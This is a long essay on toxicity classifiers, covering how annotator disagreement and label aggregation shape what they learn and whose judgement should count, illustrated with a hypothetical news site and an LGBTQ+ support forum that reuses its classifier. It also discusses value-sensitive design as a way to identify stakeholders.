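# Whose values a content classifier should represent: using value-sensitive design and dataset documentation to specify stakeholders

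## What a content classifier learns from the people who label its data

A content classifier is a model that assigns posts or comments to categories, such as toxic or not toxic. News sites, forums and social media companies use classifiers to hide comments, to warn people before they post, or to sort the queue that human moderators work through. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which people called annotators label a large number of examples and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Where annotators disagree, the classifier can match only some of them, so building one involves choosing whose judgement to reproduce, even if nobody on the project thinks of it as a choice.

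Much of the evidence on what classifiers learn from their labelers concerns Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will switch off at the end of 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Some newer systems give a general-purpose language model a written policy instead of training on thousands of labels, but their builders still need human labels to check whether the model applies the policy properly.

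### From posts to decisions

Suppose a news site wants a classifier for its comment section. (The support forum discussed later is also hypothetical.) The site collects old comments and pays several members of the general public to label each one. Jigsaw did much the same for Perspective. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers had a written definition and eight examples, but they did not see the conversation around the comment.

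The site now has several labels per comment and must combine them into one. This step is called aggregation, and it usually means taking a majority vote or an average. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven of ten people call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood of toxicity. The benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used another method, in which two annotators applied written guidelines and a third settled most of the remaining disputes.

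During training, the algorithm then learns to predict the combined label from the text alone. The trained model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to pick a threshold, the score at which the site acts. Coral, which makes comment software for news organisations, shipped its Perspective plug-in with a default threshold of 0.8 and let each newsroom change it. Finally, the site deploys the classifier and decides how to handle comments that reach the threshold. It might remove them or only flag them for a moderator.

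Minority views drop out when annotators' labels are aggregated. Suppose five annotators read a joke about a gay politician's wedding, and three label it not toxic while two label it toxic. A majority vote records "not toxic", the same label given to a comment that all five found harmless, so the training algorithm can't distinguish the disputed label from the unanimous one. An average would preserve the split as a score of 0.4, but the site still has to publish or hide the joke, and at any threshold above 0.4 it publishes the joke.

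This matters a good deal if the same two kinds of people are outvoted on every joke of this sort, because the classifier is then trained thousands of times to treat their view as wrong. It would matter little if the people outvoted varied from joke to joke.

Keeping the labels separate does not solve the problem on its own. Suppose the site skips aggregation and trains on all five labels. The training data then contains the same joke five times, with three "not toxic" labels and two "toxic" ones, and no information about who gave which. A standard training procedure penalises a score of *q* on this comment by an average of −[0.4 ln *q* + 0.6 ln(1 − *q*)]. That penalty is smallest at *q* = 0.4, so the model learns the same score it would have learned from the average. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a paper on choosing whose judgement a trained classifier follows, makes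 the general point that an algorithm that minimises its total error does best by predicting the opinions of the largest group.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three models trained on HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The first model was trained on majority labels, the second on the proportions of each label, and the third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On posts where the workers disagreed, all three models matched the majority label about 70% of the time. The researchers caution that they averaged the third model's outputs before scoring them, which in effect repeats the vote.

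### How much annotators disagree

The largest early measurement came in 2021 from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants worked through sets of 20 comments, rating each from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic" and stating whether they would personally want to see it. Every comment got five ratings. (The totals work out at about 31 ratings per participant, so some people presumably did more than one set.)

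All five raters agreed on only 15% of the comments. Even when the median rating was "not at all toxic", they were unanimous on 28%. These figures overstate disagreement in an ordinary comment stream, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled comments in the range of Perspective scores where a pilot study had found people most divided.

Some of the disagreement was between groups. Holding other traits constant, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of rating a comment toxic by 1.64. If a non-LGBTQ+ participant had a 20% chance of rating a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participant would have about a 29% chance. The multiplier was 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, compared with those to whom it was not, and 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content. Having merely witnessed such content lowered the odds, with a multiplier of 0.78. Gender made no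 significant difference.

LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the participants. If the news site randomly drew five annotators for each comment from a similar pool, LGBTQ+ annotators would be the majority on about 3% of comments.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the ratings with Perspective's scores and found a weak correlation (*r* = 0.39). They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, and as flagged by Perspective if it scored above 0.75. Perspective mostly matched the raters on low-scoring comments, but on comments it scored at 0.9 or more, it matched them only 51% of the time. Of 100 comments the researchers examined that Perspective had scored far too high, 82% contained profanity that bothered nobody, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!" Of 100 that it had scored far too low, 39% were identity attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

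The paper's headline figure, an 86% improvement in accuracy, suggests that a different threshold for each person could close the gap. Accuracy here refers to predicting whether a participant wanted to see the comment. The best single threshold for everyone gave an accuracy of 0.37, while individual thresholds gave an average of 0.68 and left 71.5% of participants better off.

The 86% gain mostly reflects a poor starting point, although people clearly do differ in how much they tolerate. Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise F1, a measure that balances catching unwanted comments against flagging wanted ones. The shared threshold had a precision of 0.35, meaning that about a third of the comments it flagged were unwanted. Combined with its accuracy of 0.37, this implies that it flagged nearly everything, and that a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right about 65%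 of the time. The researchers also appear to have tested each personal threshold on the same few ratings they used to pick it, which would inflate the result.

Thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy much less. Separate thresholds by age raised it by 20.6%, while those by race lowered it slightly and those by LGBTQ+ status did not change it.

### Separating disagreement from noise

Some of this disagreement must be carelessness. People misread, click the wrong button, or would answer differently on another day. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to remove that part and see what disagreement remains.

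Their method relies on cases where the same annotator labelled the same item twice. Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability *p*. They will contradict themselves when they slip on exactly one of the two occasions, which happens with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Researchers can observe *r* and solve for *p*:

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Jigsaw's public toxicity dataset of 1.8 million comments contains about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments where opinion divided roughly 60 to 40, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives *p* ≈ 0.18, where *p* is the chance that a label differs from the annotator's usual answer. With two categories, the corrected share for a label is (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). This correction changes the three-to-two split over the wedding joke from 60–40 to about 65–35. Noise accounts for a little of the split,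 and the rest seems to come from people who would give the same answers again.

Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and scored classifiers against all ten instead of a single majority label. One of their measures was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

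On the conventional test, the best published model on this dataset scored 0.95. An "oracle" built for comparison, which always outputs the majority label, would score a perfect 1 on that test but scored 0.73 against the corrected labels. A real model, using a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 on the conventional test to 0.726 against the corrected labels. The oracle's recall, perhaps the more informative figure, was only 0.49, which means that when an individual annotator's settled view was that a comment was toxic, the majority label agreed about half the time.

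The same procedure barely changed the oracle's accuracy at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses (99.7%) and lowered it by about nine points on sorting simple images (91.1%), so the drop seems to come from contested tasks rather than the method. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how noise is handled. The oracle scored 0.70 with no correction for noise and 0.81 with a second way of estimating it.

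Work since the two 2021 studies has not overturned their basic picture, but it complicates both halves. On noise, *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a 2025 finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around a quarter of the time across four language tasks. On the other half, Muhumuza and colleagues examined HateXplain posts on which annotators divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". HateXplain had asked annotators to highlight the words behind their decisions, and in 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had highlighted substantially overlapping words. This is consistent with annotators reading a post the same way but having different thresholds for hate speech, though with three annotators per post and no demographic data, the study cannot separate cultural differences from personal ones.

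Shared rules don't remove all disagreement between moderators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a case where moderators of the same community had taken opposing actions. Almost half of those disputed entries came from cases involving a bot, and the communities were mostly political or controversial, so the rate among human moderators elsewhere could well be lower.

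### Three places where values get in

Annotators are the most obvious source of a classifier's values, but the people who write their instructions also shape them. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw's instructions to annotators put an "or" between the two conditions, so rudeness alone was enough. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model therefore learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read, a difference the annotators did not choose. Instructions can also differ in whether annotators should give their own opinion (descriptive annotation) or apply a written rule (prescriptive annotation).

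Whoever sets the threshold also affects which comments are removed. Even with the same annotators and instructions, a comment that scores 0.6 is removed from a site that acts at 0.5 and stays up on one that acts at 0.8. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of automated moderation, calls the right operating point "a value choice" and does not specify one.

Keeping the three apart helps when a classifier is reused on a different site. In the second half of the invented example, an LGBTQ+ support forum that cannot afford its own labels takes over the news site's classifier. Forum members use reclaimed slurs among themselves and quote abuse they have received, and some visitors attack them without swearing. Changing the threshold is easy but unlikely to be enough. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also hides more of the members' own conversation, and a higher one does the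 reverse. The threshold only sets the cut-off on a ranking learned from the general public's labels. If the model ranks a member's "I am a gay man" as more toxic than a polite insult, as early versions of Perspective, which scored that sentence as toxic, might have done, no threshold will hide the insult and leave the member's sentence visible.

The forum's members would not all give the same answer either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had LGBTQIA+ annotators judge 100 posts containing a reclaimed anti-gay slur. Agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure is rough because the group had fewer than ten people, recruited through networks of AI researchers, but it is low enough to rule out treating "the LGBTQ+ view" as a single label that can be collected.

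Two practices aim to make the choice explicit before training starts. Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the people who use a technology or are affected by it, finding out what they consider important, and designing the technology accordingly. The news site would identify who reads the comments, who writes them and who is mentioned in them before hiring annotators. Dataset documentation is a structured account of how and why a dataset was made, and by whom. With it, the forum could learn that the labels came from the general public, and what instructions the annotators received, before relying on the labels.

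*Jury Learning* acknowledges that value-sensitive design and dataset documentation can help specify whose voices a classifier should emulate. But it objects that collecting data this way requires the builder to know the right annotators at the outset and to have the money for a new dataset whenever the stakeholders change. The news site had no reason to think of the forum when it hired its annotators, and the forum has no budget to hire its own.

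## Grounds for choosing whose judgement counts

The support forum has to decide whose judgement a classifier should reproduce before it can say whether the news site's classifier is suitable. There are at least five candidates, and they can disagree about a single comment. Suppose a member posts, "Eleven years at this firm and I'm still the only dyke in the building. Send help." People have long used the word "dyke" to insult lesbians, and many lesbians now use it to describe themselves, a practice known as reclamation.

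Judgements of comments containing slurs depend heavily on who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates, inserted eight slurs into them, and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators whether the results were harmful. The annotators called 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% harmful if the author did not. The instructions account for part of that gap, because they listed nine things that count as harmful when an outsider does them, such as using a slur pejoratively, and only two that count regardless of the author.

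In the forum member's comment, "I'm" gives the author away. Classifiers have made poor use of such clues. Among posts whose wording clearly placed the author in the group, only 8% of those that Perspective flagged were harmful by the annotators' standard. (Few of these posts were harmful to begin with, which lowers the figure for any classifier.)

### Everyone equally

The news site sampled the general public and let the majority decide. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the usual reasons for majority voting: more people live under rules they endorsed, each person counts equally, and groups may decide better than individuals. Majority voting also spares the site from deciding which group deserves more say.

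Majority voting can overrule the same people every time. Gordon and colleagues draw on political theory in *Jury Learning*, pointing out that strict majority rule tends to exclude minority viewpoints and that governments therefore add checks such as a second legislative chamber. Ordinary label aggregation has no such check, so what happens to the forum member's comment depends on how strangers react to one word.

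A defender of equal votes could require a supermajority instead of a simple majority. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that this can be more democratic when an entrenched minority needs protection. If the site hid a comment only when four of five annotators called it toxic, the forum member's joke would be more likely to stay up, but so would an attack on lesbians that only lesbians recognise as an attack.

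"Everyone" also needs a definition. The group cannot vote on its own membership, because that vote would already need an electorate. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) defends the all-affected-interests principle, which gives a say to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. According to reading notes on the article (2021), Goodin includes possible effects because the actual ones depend on the outcome. For example, hiding the comment affects its author, while leaving it up affects a reader whom the word hurts.

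Goodin accepts that his principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He thinks including people with no stake in a decision does no harm, because they will vote at random and make no difference to the result.

That step fails for annotators. Suppose that 16 of 100 annotators are LGBTQ+, and that 12 of those 16 call the forum member's comment harmless. If the other 84 answered at random, they would split about 42 to 42, and the comment would pass by roughly 54 to 46. If instead 60% of them disliked the word enough to call the comment toxic, it would fail by about the same margin. Goodin concedes in a footnote that non-random votes from unaffected people would be a cause for concern. Annotators' votes are normally non-random, because annotators have opinions about slurs whether or not a slur could apply to them.

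One way to repair the all-affected principle is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, call this the more natural reading, and note that many theorists apply the principle to companies as well as governments. They also report that the political scientist Robert Dahl had doubts, asking whether people who pay more tax should then get more votes.

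*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses another possibility, a scheme that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they choose. Lesbian annotators could then use their votes on comments about lesbians, and nobody would have to rank these annotators' interests above other people's. The scheme would work only if annotators used their votes where they had most at stake, and paid crowd workers have little reason to do so.

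### The people a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that when a statement may demean a group, that group's members are usually well placed to judge it, because it affects them most and they probably have the most relevant experience of the harm. By this reasoning, lesbians would judge the forum member's comment, and most would presumably let it stand once they saw that she was talking about herself.

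Other comments have more than one target. Suppose a gay man writes on the forum that his old church is run by bigots who wish he were dead. His comment targets the congregation, and Kumar and colleagues found that very religious people are more likely than others to rate a comment toxic. If the target's judgement always counts, the congregation gets to decide whether he may describe what happened to him. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has more difficulty with statements that set groups against each other.

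Identifying the groups a comment targets is difficult even in simpler cases. One system predicts those groups and then how their members would rate the comment. It named exactly the right groups for 58 of the 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand.

Fleisig and colleagues offer a reasonable answer to both problems by making a weaker claim. They propose treating disagreement between the targeted group and the majority as a warning that the majority label may be wrong, and sending those comments to human moderators. They also want predictions of the group's opinions to supplement recruitment from the group, because a model can easily attribute one opinion to people who hold several. Under this approach, the majority can no longer override the people a comment targets, and moderators consider the congregation's judgement without being bound by it.

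### The community where the comment appears

Forum members know the conventions of the place. They also live with the results, whether the classifier misses abuse or hides their jokes.

Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) helps to explain why this might matter morally, although the chapter is about voters and territory. People who live near each other have traditionally made decisions together because they interact often, deeply, predictably and over a wide range of matters. Goodin argues that those features were always what mattered morally, and that distance was only a rough proxy for them. By that test, the regulars of a support forum have a good claim to govern their own conversation, while occasional commenters on a national news site have a much weaker one.

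But a forum for people who despise lesbians would also have regulars and conventions, and its members would approve of using the same word as an insult. Goodin argues that democratic theory need not take existing communities as given. If it had to, a community where one person in a thousand can vote would be no less democratic than any other. Gabriel similarly argues that widespread support within a society does not justify practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life.

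Community membership can still be a ground for choosing whose judgement counts, but only where the effects stay inside the community. The forum member's joke is about herself and is addressed to people who understand how she means it, whereas a post on the hostile forum is about people who are absent and have no say there. Members can therefore decide how they talk to and about each other, with some outside limit to protect everyone else.

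A survey of current members would miss people who quit the forum because they could not bear the word, so it would make the word look more welcome than it is.

### Training and lived experience

Standpoint epistemology, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed, holds that people in a subordinate social position can come to understand things about that position that others tend to miss. On most versions, people gain this understanding by reflecting on their situation, often together, and belonging to the group is not enough. Choosing judges on this ground therefore differs from simply asking the targeted group, because some members may lack the understanding and some outsiders may acquire part of it.

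In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) make a practical version of the argument by treating lived experience as expertise, comparable to a doctor's when labelling medical images. They note that this expertise does not always follow demographic lines. They cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned hate speech models. Fleisig and colleagues cite the same study as finding that less experienced annotators were more likely to call something hate speech. If that holds for reclaimed slurs, experienced annotators would wrongly flag the forum member less often.

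Someone must decide who counts as an expert, however, and activists probably have firm opinions about what should be removed as well as what words mean. Calling something "better-aligned" assumes a standard to align with. A critic could fairly say that choosing activists as annotators builds their politics into the classifier under the name of expertise.

The best reply is to let the experts decide what a comment means, but not what the forum should allow. An experienced reader can tell better than others can whether a commenter is using "dyke" to describe herself, to threaten someone or to quote someone else. Knowing the history of the word does not give anyone the authority to decide whether the forum should allow people to describe themselves with a slur. The moderators who composed juries for *Jury Learning* cited relevant experience more often than any other reason for giving a group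 more voice, but the researchers did not ask them to separate the two questions.

### The body that answers for the rules

The remaining option is for the forum's owners to write a rule that annotators apply. Denton and colleagues accept that a developer may want annotators to set aside their lived experience when a dataset is meant to capture a platform's policy. The forum member could read the rule before posting, and if a moderator removed her comment, she could argue that the rule permits it. If the only standard were how a panel of annotators felt, she would struggle to show that anyone had made a mistake.

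A platform can have a good rule and still make bad decisions. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use against men they regard as effeminate. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, the caption explained that someone had abused the user with one of the words and that the post was an attempt to reclaim them. Meta removed the post as hate speech. *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, overturned the removal because an exception in Meta's policy already covered the post.

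The Oversight Board has since criticised Meta for repeated errors of this kind, including in cases about a drag performance and a Pride post. In another case, *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, moderators missed the context of slurs in a political poem because they had looked at only one of the several images that contained it.

Automated systems have had similar trouble. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement with the majority view of community annotators ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30.

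Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy of one system, Google's ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, this lowered the system's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma flagged fewer harmless posts, but they conclude that it had become more lenient overall and no better at telling the two uses apart. Most of the systems they tested date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

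Defenders of this ground can answer that moderators misapplied the rule in these cases, and that Meta's removals can be called errors only because the exception was written down. I accept that, but the rule-writers still need someone else's judgement to find out whether moderators are applying the rule properly. For a rule about reclaimed slurs, they need people who can recognise when a slur is being reclaimed.

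### Weighing the speaker against the target

Most toxicity researchers ask annotators how a comment strikes them as readers. This captures the target's perspective fairly well but very little of the speaker's.

The target has an interest in using the forum without abuse. People who meet enough abuse leave, so protecting them also protects their speech. The speaker has an interest in not being silenced. If the forum removed the member's joke, it would also be treating her word for herself as abuse, in a place she may have joined because she had nowhere else to talk. Dorn and colleagues note that online spaces are often vital to transgender and non-binary people where local support is scarce. The Oversight Board has called the over-moderation of persecuted minorities "a serious and widespread threat to their freedom of expression."

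A simple calculation keeps both interests in view. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is harmful, *T* the cost to targets of leaving a harmful comment up, and *S* the cost to the speaker of hiding a harmless one. Hiding the comment does less expected damage when *pT* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *T*)

If the two harms count equally, the forum should hide comments that are more likely than not to be harmful. If harm to targets counts four times as much as the other, it should hide any comment whose probability of being harmful is above 0.2.

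The figures from Dorn and colleagues illustrate how much the setting matters. Suppose a comment contains a slur but gives no clue to whether its author belongs to the group concerned, and that a share *g* of the people who post slurs on the site do belong to it. Then *p* = 0.155*g* + 0.824(1 − *g*). On the forum, with *g* at 0.9, *p* is about 0.22. On the news site, with *g* at 0.3, it is about 0.62. If harm to targets and harm to speakers count equally, the comment stays up on the forum and comes down on the news site. When the author plainly belongs to the group, as the forum member does, *p* falls to 0.155, and hiding her comment makes sense only if harm to targets counts more than five times as much as harm to speakers.

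These numbers are only illustrative, because Dorn and colleagues started from tweets that seemed harmless and gave annotators a definition that treats outsiders differently. Still, the calculation separates two decisions that a toxicity label combines. Annotators can help to estimate *p*, but somebody has to choose *S* and *T*, because collecting more labels can't determine them.

### From "toxic" to "remove it"

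Even if all annotators agree that a comment is toxic, that doesn't settle whether the forum should remove it. The two judgements can differ partly because of what annotators are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of collecting labels for four made-up rules, which covered clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, without seeing any rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any prohibited feature was present. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 items under each method.

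People were consistently more likely to say that an item had a prohibited feature than that it broke the rule. Models trained on the feature labels therefore found too many violations. The two kinds of label differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Balagopalan and colleagues nevertheless list Perspective among the systems that use factual labels to judge whether a rule has been broken. If the forum wants to know whether a comment breaks its rule, it should ask annotators exactly that.

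The remaining gap between "this group judges the comment toxic" and "the forum ought to remove it" is moral, and asking annotators better questions won't close it. Annotators may correctly apply a bad rule, and a group that approves of a rule can be mistaken. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people once accepted many serious injustices. The forum therefore needs a further reason why this group's judgement should bind the person who wrote the comment. Value-sensitive design may not provide one, since critics say it lacks an ethical theory.

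Gabriel proposes looking for that reason in a fair procedure. People hold different moral views, and even someone who had found the true view could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. The task is then to find principles that people with different views could accept as fair. One method comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society.

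Someone choosing the forum's rule behind such a veil would not know whether she was the woman making the joke, a newcomer who last heard the word from an attacker, or a visitor who had come to cause trouble. She would have good reason to protect self-description and to ban attacks. It is much less clear what she would choose for a lesbian who calls another member a dyke during a quarrel. The method rules out one-sided policies but leaves many borderline comments undecided.

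A fair procedure also gives the losing side a reason to accept a decision, which matters a lot on a forum where somebody will always lose, but it can't make the decision right. Gordon and colleagues describe their approach as procedural justice and say that it does not guarantee fair outcomes, because if a practitioner selects racist jurors, the resulting model will be racist. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must also support citizens' rights and produce substantively fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. The forum would therefore need to check whose comments its classifier removes, however carefully it had chosen the represented group.

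### Who may choose, and who answers for it

The developer who trains a classifier usually decides by default whose judgement counts when picking an annotation service. Developers have the weakest claim to make that decision. The news site's developer, for example, has no obligation to the forum's members.

The platform has a better claim, because it decides what happens to comments and its users know whom to complain to. But it also has its own interests. A company that sells advertising may prefer a classifier that hides anything awkward, and it can save money by not asking who is harmed by the classifier's mistakes.

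A community vote would give members a decision they had endorsed, which Gabriel treats as a source of legitimacy beyond the merits of the principle they choose. The forum would first have to decide who could vote, and then the vote might not produce a winner. Suppose members fall into three equal blocs with these preferences:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
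| A | Targeted group | Forum members | Owners' rule |
| B | Forum members | Owners' rule | Targeted group |
| C | Owners' rule | Targeted group | Forum members |

Of three blocs, two prefer the targeted group to forum members, two prefer forum members to the owners' rule, and two prefer the owners' rule to the targeted group. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore determine the result. Gabriel mentions the paradoxes of voting as a reason for caution, though he thinks public discussion can still help people compare proposals.

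A citizens' panel is a group of randomly selected people who hear evidence and deliberate. Its members have time to learn about the reclamation of slurs, and trolls cannot flood it with new accounts. A panel suits a large platform whose decisions affect millions of people who will never meet. For a support forum, it would be expensive, and most of its members would be outsiders.

Someone has to authorise each of these bodies. In practice, the chain of authorisation has to end with someone who can change the decision and whom the people affected can contact. For the forum, that is its owners, provided they ask members first and let them object. Gordon and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations publish the composition of a jury so that stakeholders can contest it, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the exclusion of a juror.

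Consultation can also become an excuse. Gordon and colleagues warn that their method could help platforms avoid taking a position on policy and escape blame for individual decisions. When the forum member complains, the owners could reply that lesbians judged her comment and found it toxic. Even if true, this would be a poor answer, because the owners chose which lesbians to ask, what to ask them and how many had to agree, and then let software act on the result. Gordon and colleagues hold that an organisation deploying a classifier remains responsible for what the classifier does, and I can't see a good argument against that.

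Platforms still have reason to consult, because a platform that asks nobody is just as responsible for the decision and knows less. A fair test is whether the owners would ever overrule the group they consulted and publicly explain why when they did. Owners who would never do so have handed over the decision, and the consultation was for show if they always overrule the group.

The owners should write down their choice before they collect or reuse any labels. For the forum, a short statement would do:

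> The classifier represents people who have belonged to the forum for at least six months, including those who left in the past year. The forum's two owners chose this group, after two weeks of discussion with members, because these people read and write most of the comments here and suffer most of the harm from both abuse and wrongful removal. Our ban on attacking people outside the forum applies whatever members think of it. Objections go to the owners.

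## Identifying stakeholders and their values before collecting data

The forum's owners have now decided whose judgement the classifier should reproduce. From that decision alone, a developer would not know which posts to collect, what to ask annotators about themselves, or whether hiding a joke is worse than missing an insult. The decision also leaves out people whom the forum's members write about but who have never visited it.

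Value-sensitive design is a way to identify stakeholders and their values before building anything. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed it since the 1990s, and designers have applied it to products from web browsers to implantable medical devices. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", such as clean air or morning tea.

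### Three kinds of investigation

Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, and a team moves back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, the team thinks through who will be affected, which values are at stake and what the words for those values mean. In the empirical investigation, the team studies people through interviews, surveys or observation. In the technical investigation, the team examines what a design makes easy or difficult, or produces a new design that better supports a chosen value.

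An early project on browser cookies used all three. The researchers first worked out what informed consent requires, such as accurate information and a real opportunity to refuse. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria and found that in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default. Next they built new cookie controls for the Mozilla browser. Testing led them to add a criterion they had missed, minimal distraction, because people stop paying attention to constant requests for consent.

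On the forum, conceptual work might start with the word "safe". A member could mean that nobody attacks her, or that nobody hides her posts because of how she talks about herself. Interviews would show which of these members mean. A technical check would show whether the news site's classifier can separate insults from self-descriptions at any threshold. If it can't, the owners should know that before they ask members to choose a threshold.

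### Who is affected, and who decides that

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are the other people it affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records systems, whose designers considered doctors, hospitals and insurers but paid too little attention to patients.

In another of their examples, researchers covered an office window with a screen that showed live video of the plaza outside, to learn whether the view would help people recover from stress. The people crossing the plaza had not agreed to appear on the screen. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30, and found that more women than men were concerned about privacy, which a study of office workers alone would have missed.

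The people with the most at stake in a content classifier are often indirect stakeholders. Moderators see the scores, but a member whose post is removed may not know that a classifier exists. Who counts as a direct stakeholder depends on where the classifier runs. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) describes workshops with 18 people about building toxicity detection into a phone keyboard, where it would prompt people to reconsider a message before sending it. That design makes the sender a direct user and shifts responsibility from moderators to senders.

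A common criticism of value-sensitive design is that designers choose the stakeholders. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) note in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* that many such toolkits recommend involving stakeholders but offer little help with finding them. The method's website, *About VSD*, describes "stakeholder tokens", which help teams spot groups they have excluded, though the team still decides whether to include them.

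The better reply is to give reasons for the choice of stakeholders. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, expect designers to justify including the groups that a system affects most, and consider it equally important to explain why they left others out. Publishing those reasons lets people dispute them. If the news site had published its list of stakeholders, the forum's owners could have seen that it included nobody like their members, and objected.

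### Finding out what people value

A team can start from a ready-made list of values or let values emerge from conversation. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* points out that a list covers values widely believed to be important but may miss those specific to a setting. The best-known list for value-sensitive design includes privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. Using it, the forum's owners would think about privacy even if no member brought it up, but they would not learn that members enjoy calling themselves dykes among people who get the joke. The owners could ask open questions first, then use the list to look for gaps.

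Interviewers using this method typically ask whether a feature is "all right or not all right" and then ask why. They may also use a value scenario, a short story about a technology that draws attention to indirect stakeholders, widespread use and long-term effects. The news site might have written this one:

> Two years from now, forty small forums use our classifier. A nineteen-year-old joins one of them after her parents throw her out. She writes, "My dad called me a dyke and changed the locks," and her post disappears. Nobody tells her why, so she assumes the moderators agree with her father.

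The story raises the issues of quoted abuse, unexplained removals and reuse by strangers. It also partly answers an objection in *Jury Learning*, that builders must know the right annotators at the outset. Although the news site could not have predicted this particular forum, it could have foreseen that somebody would reuse the classifier where the general public's labels would fit poorly.

Asking people what they value raises a philosophical problem. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) reports the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits's objection that the method cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Suppose one member never wants to see a post about church, and another thinks nobody should be silenced for describing abuse they suffered. Both have named something important to them, and a survey would count the two answers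 equally.

Defenders have partly answered this objection. The 2017 survey of methods narrows the definition of a value by adding "with a focus on ethics and morality", and *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* says that values should not be construed as mere preferences. Neither gives an interviewer a way to tell the two apart. Asking "why?" helps more. The first member might say that church bores her, or that the forum is a refuge for people who fled abusive congregations. The second reason deserves far more weight, although somebody still has to judge it.

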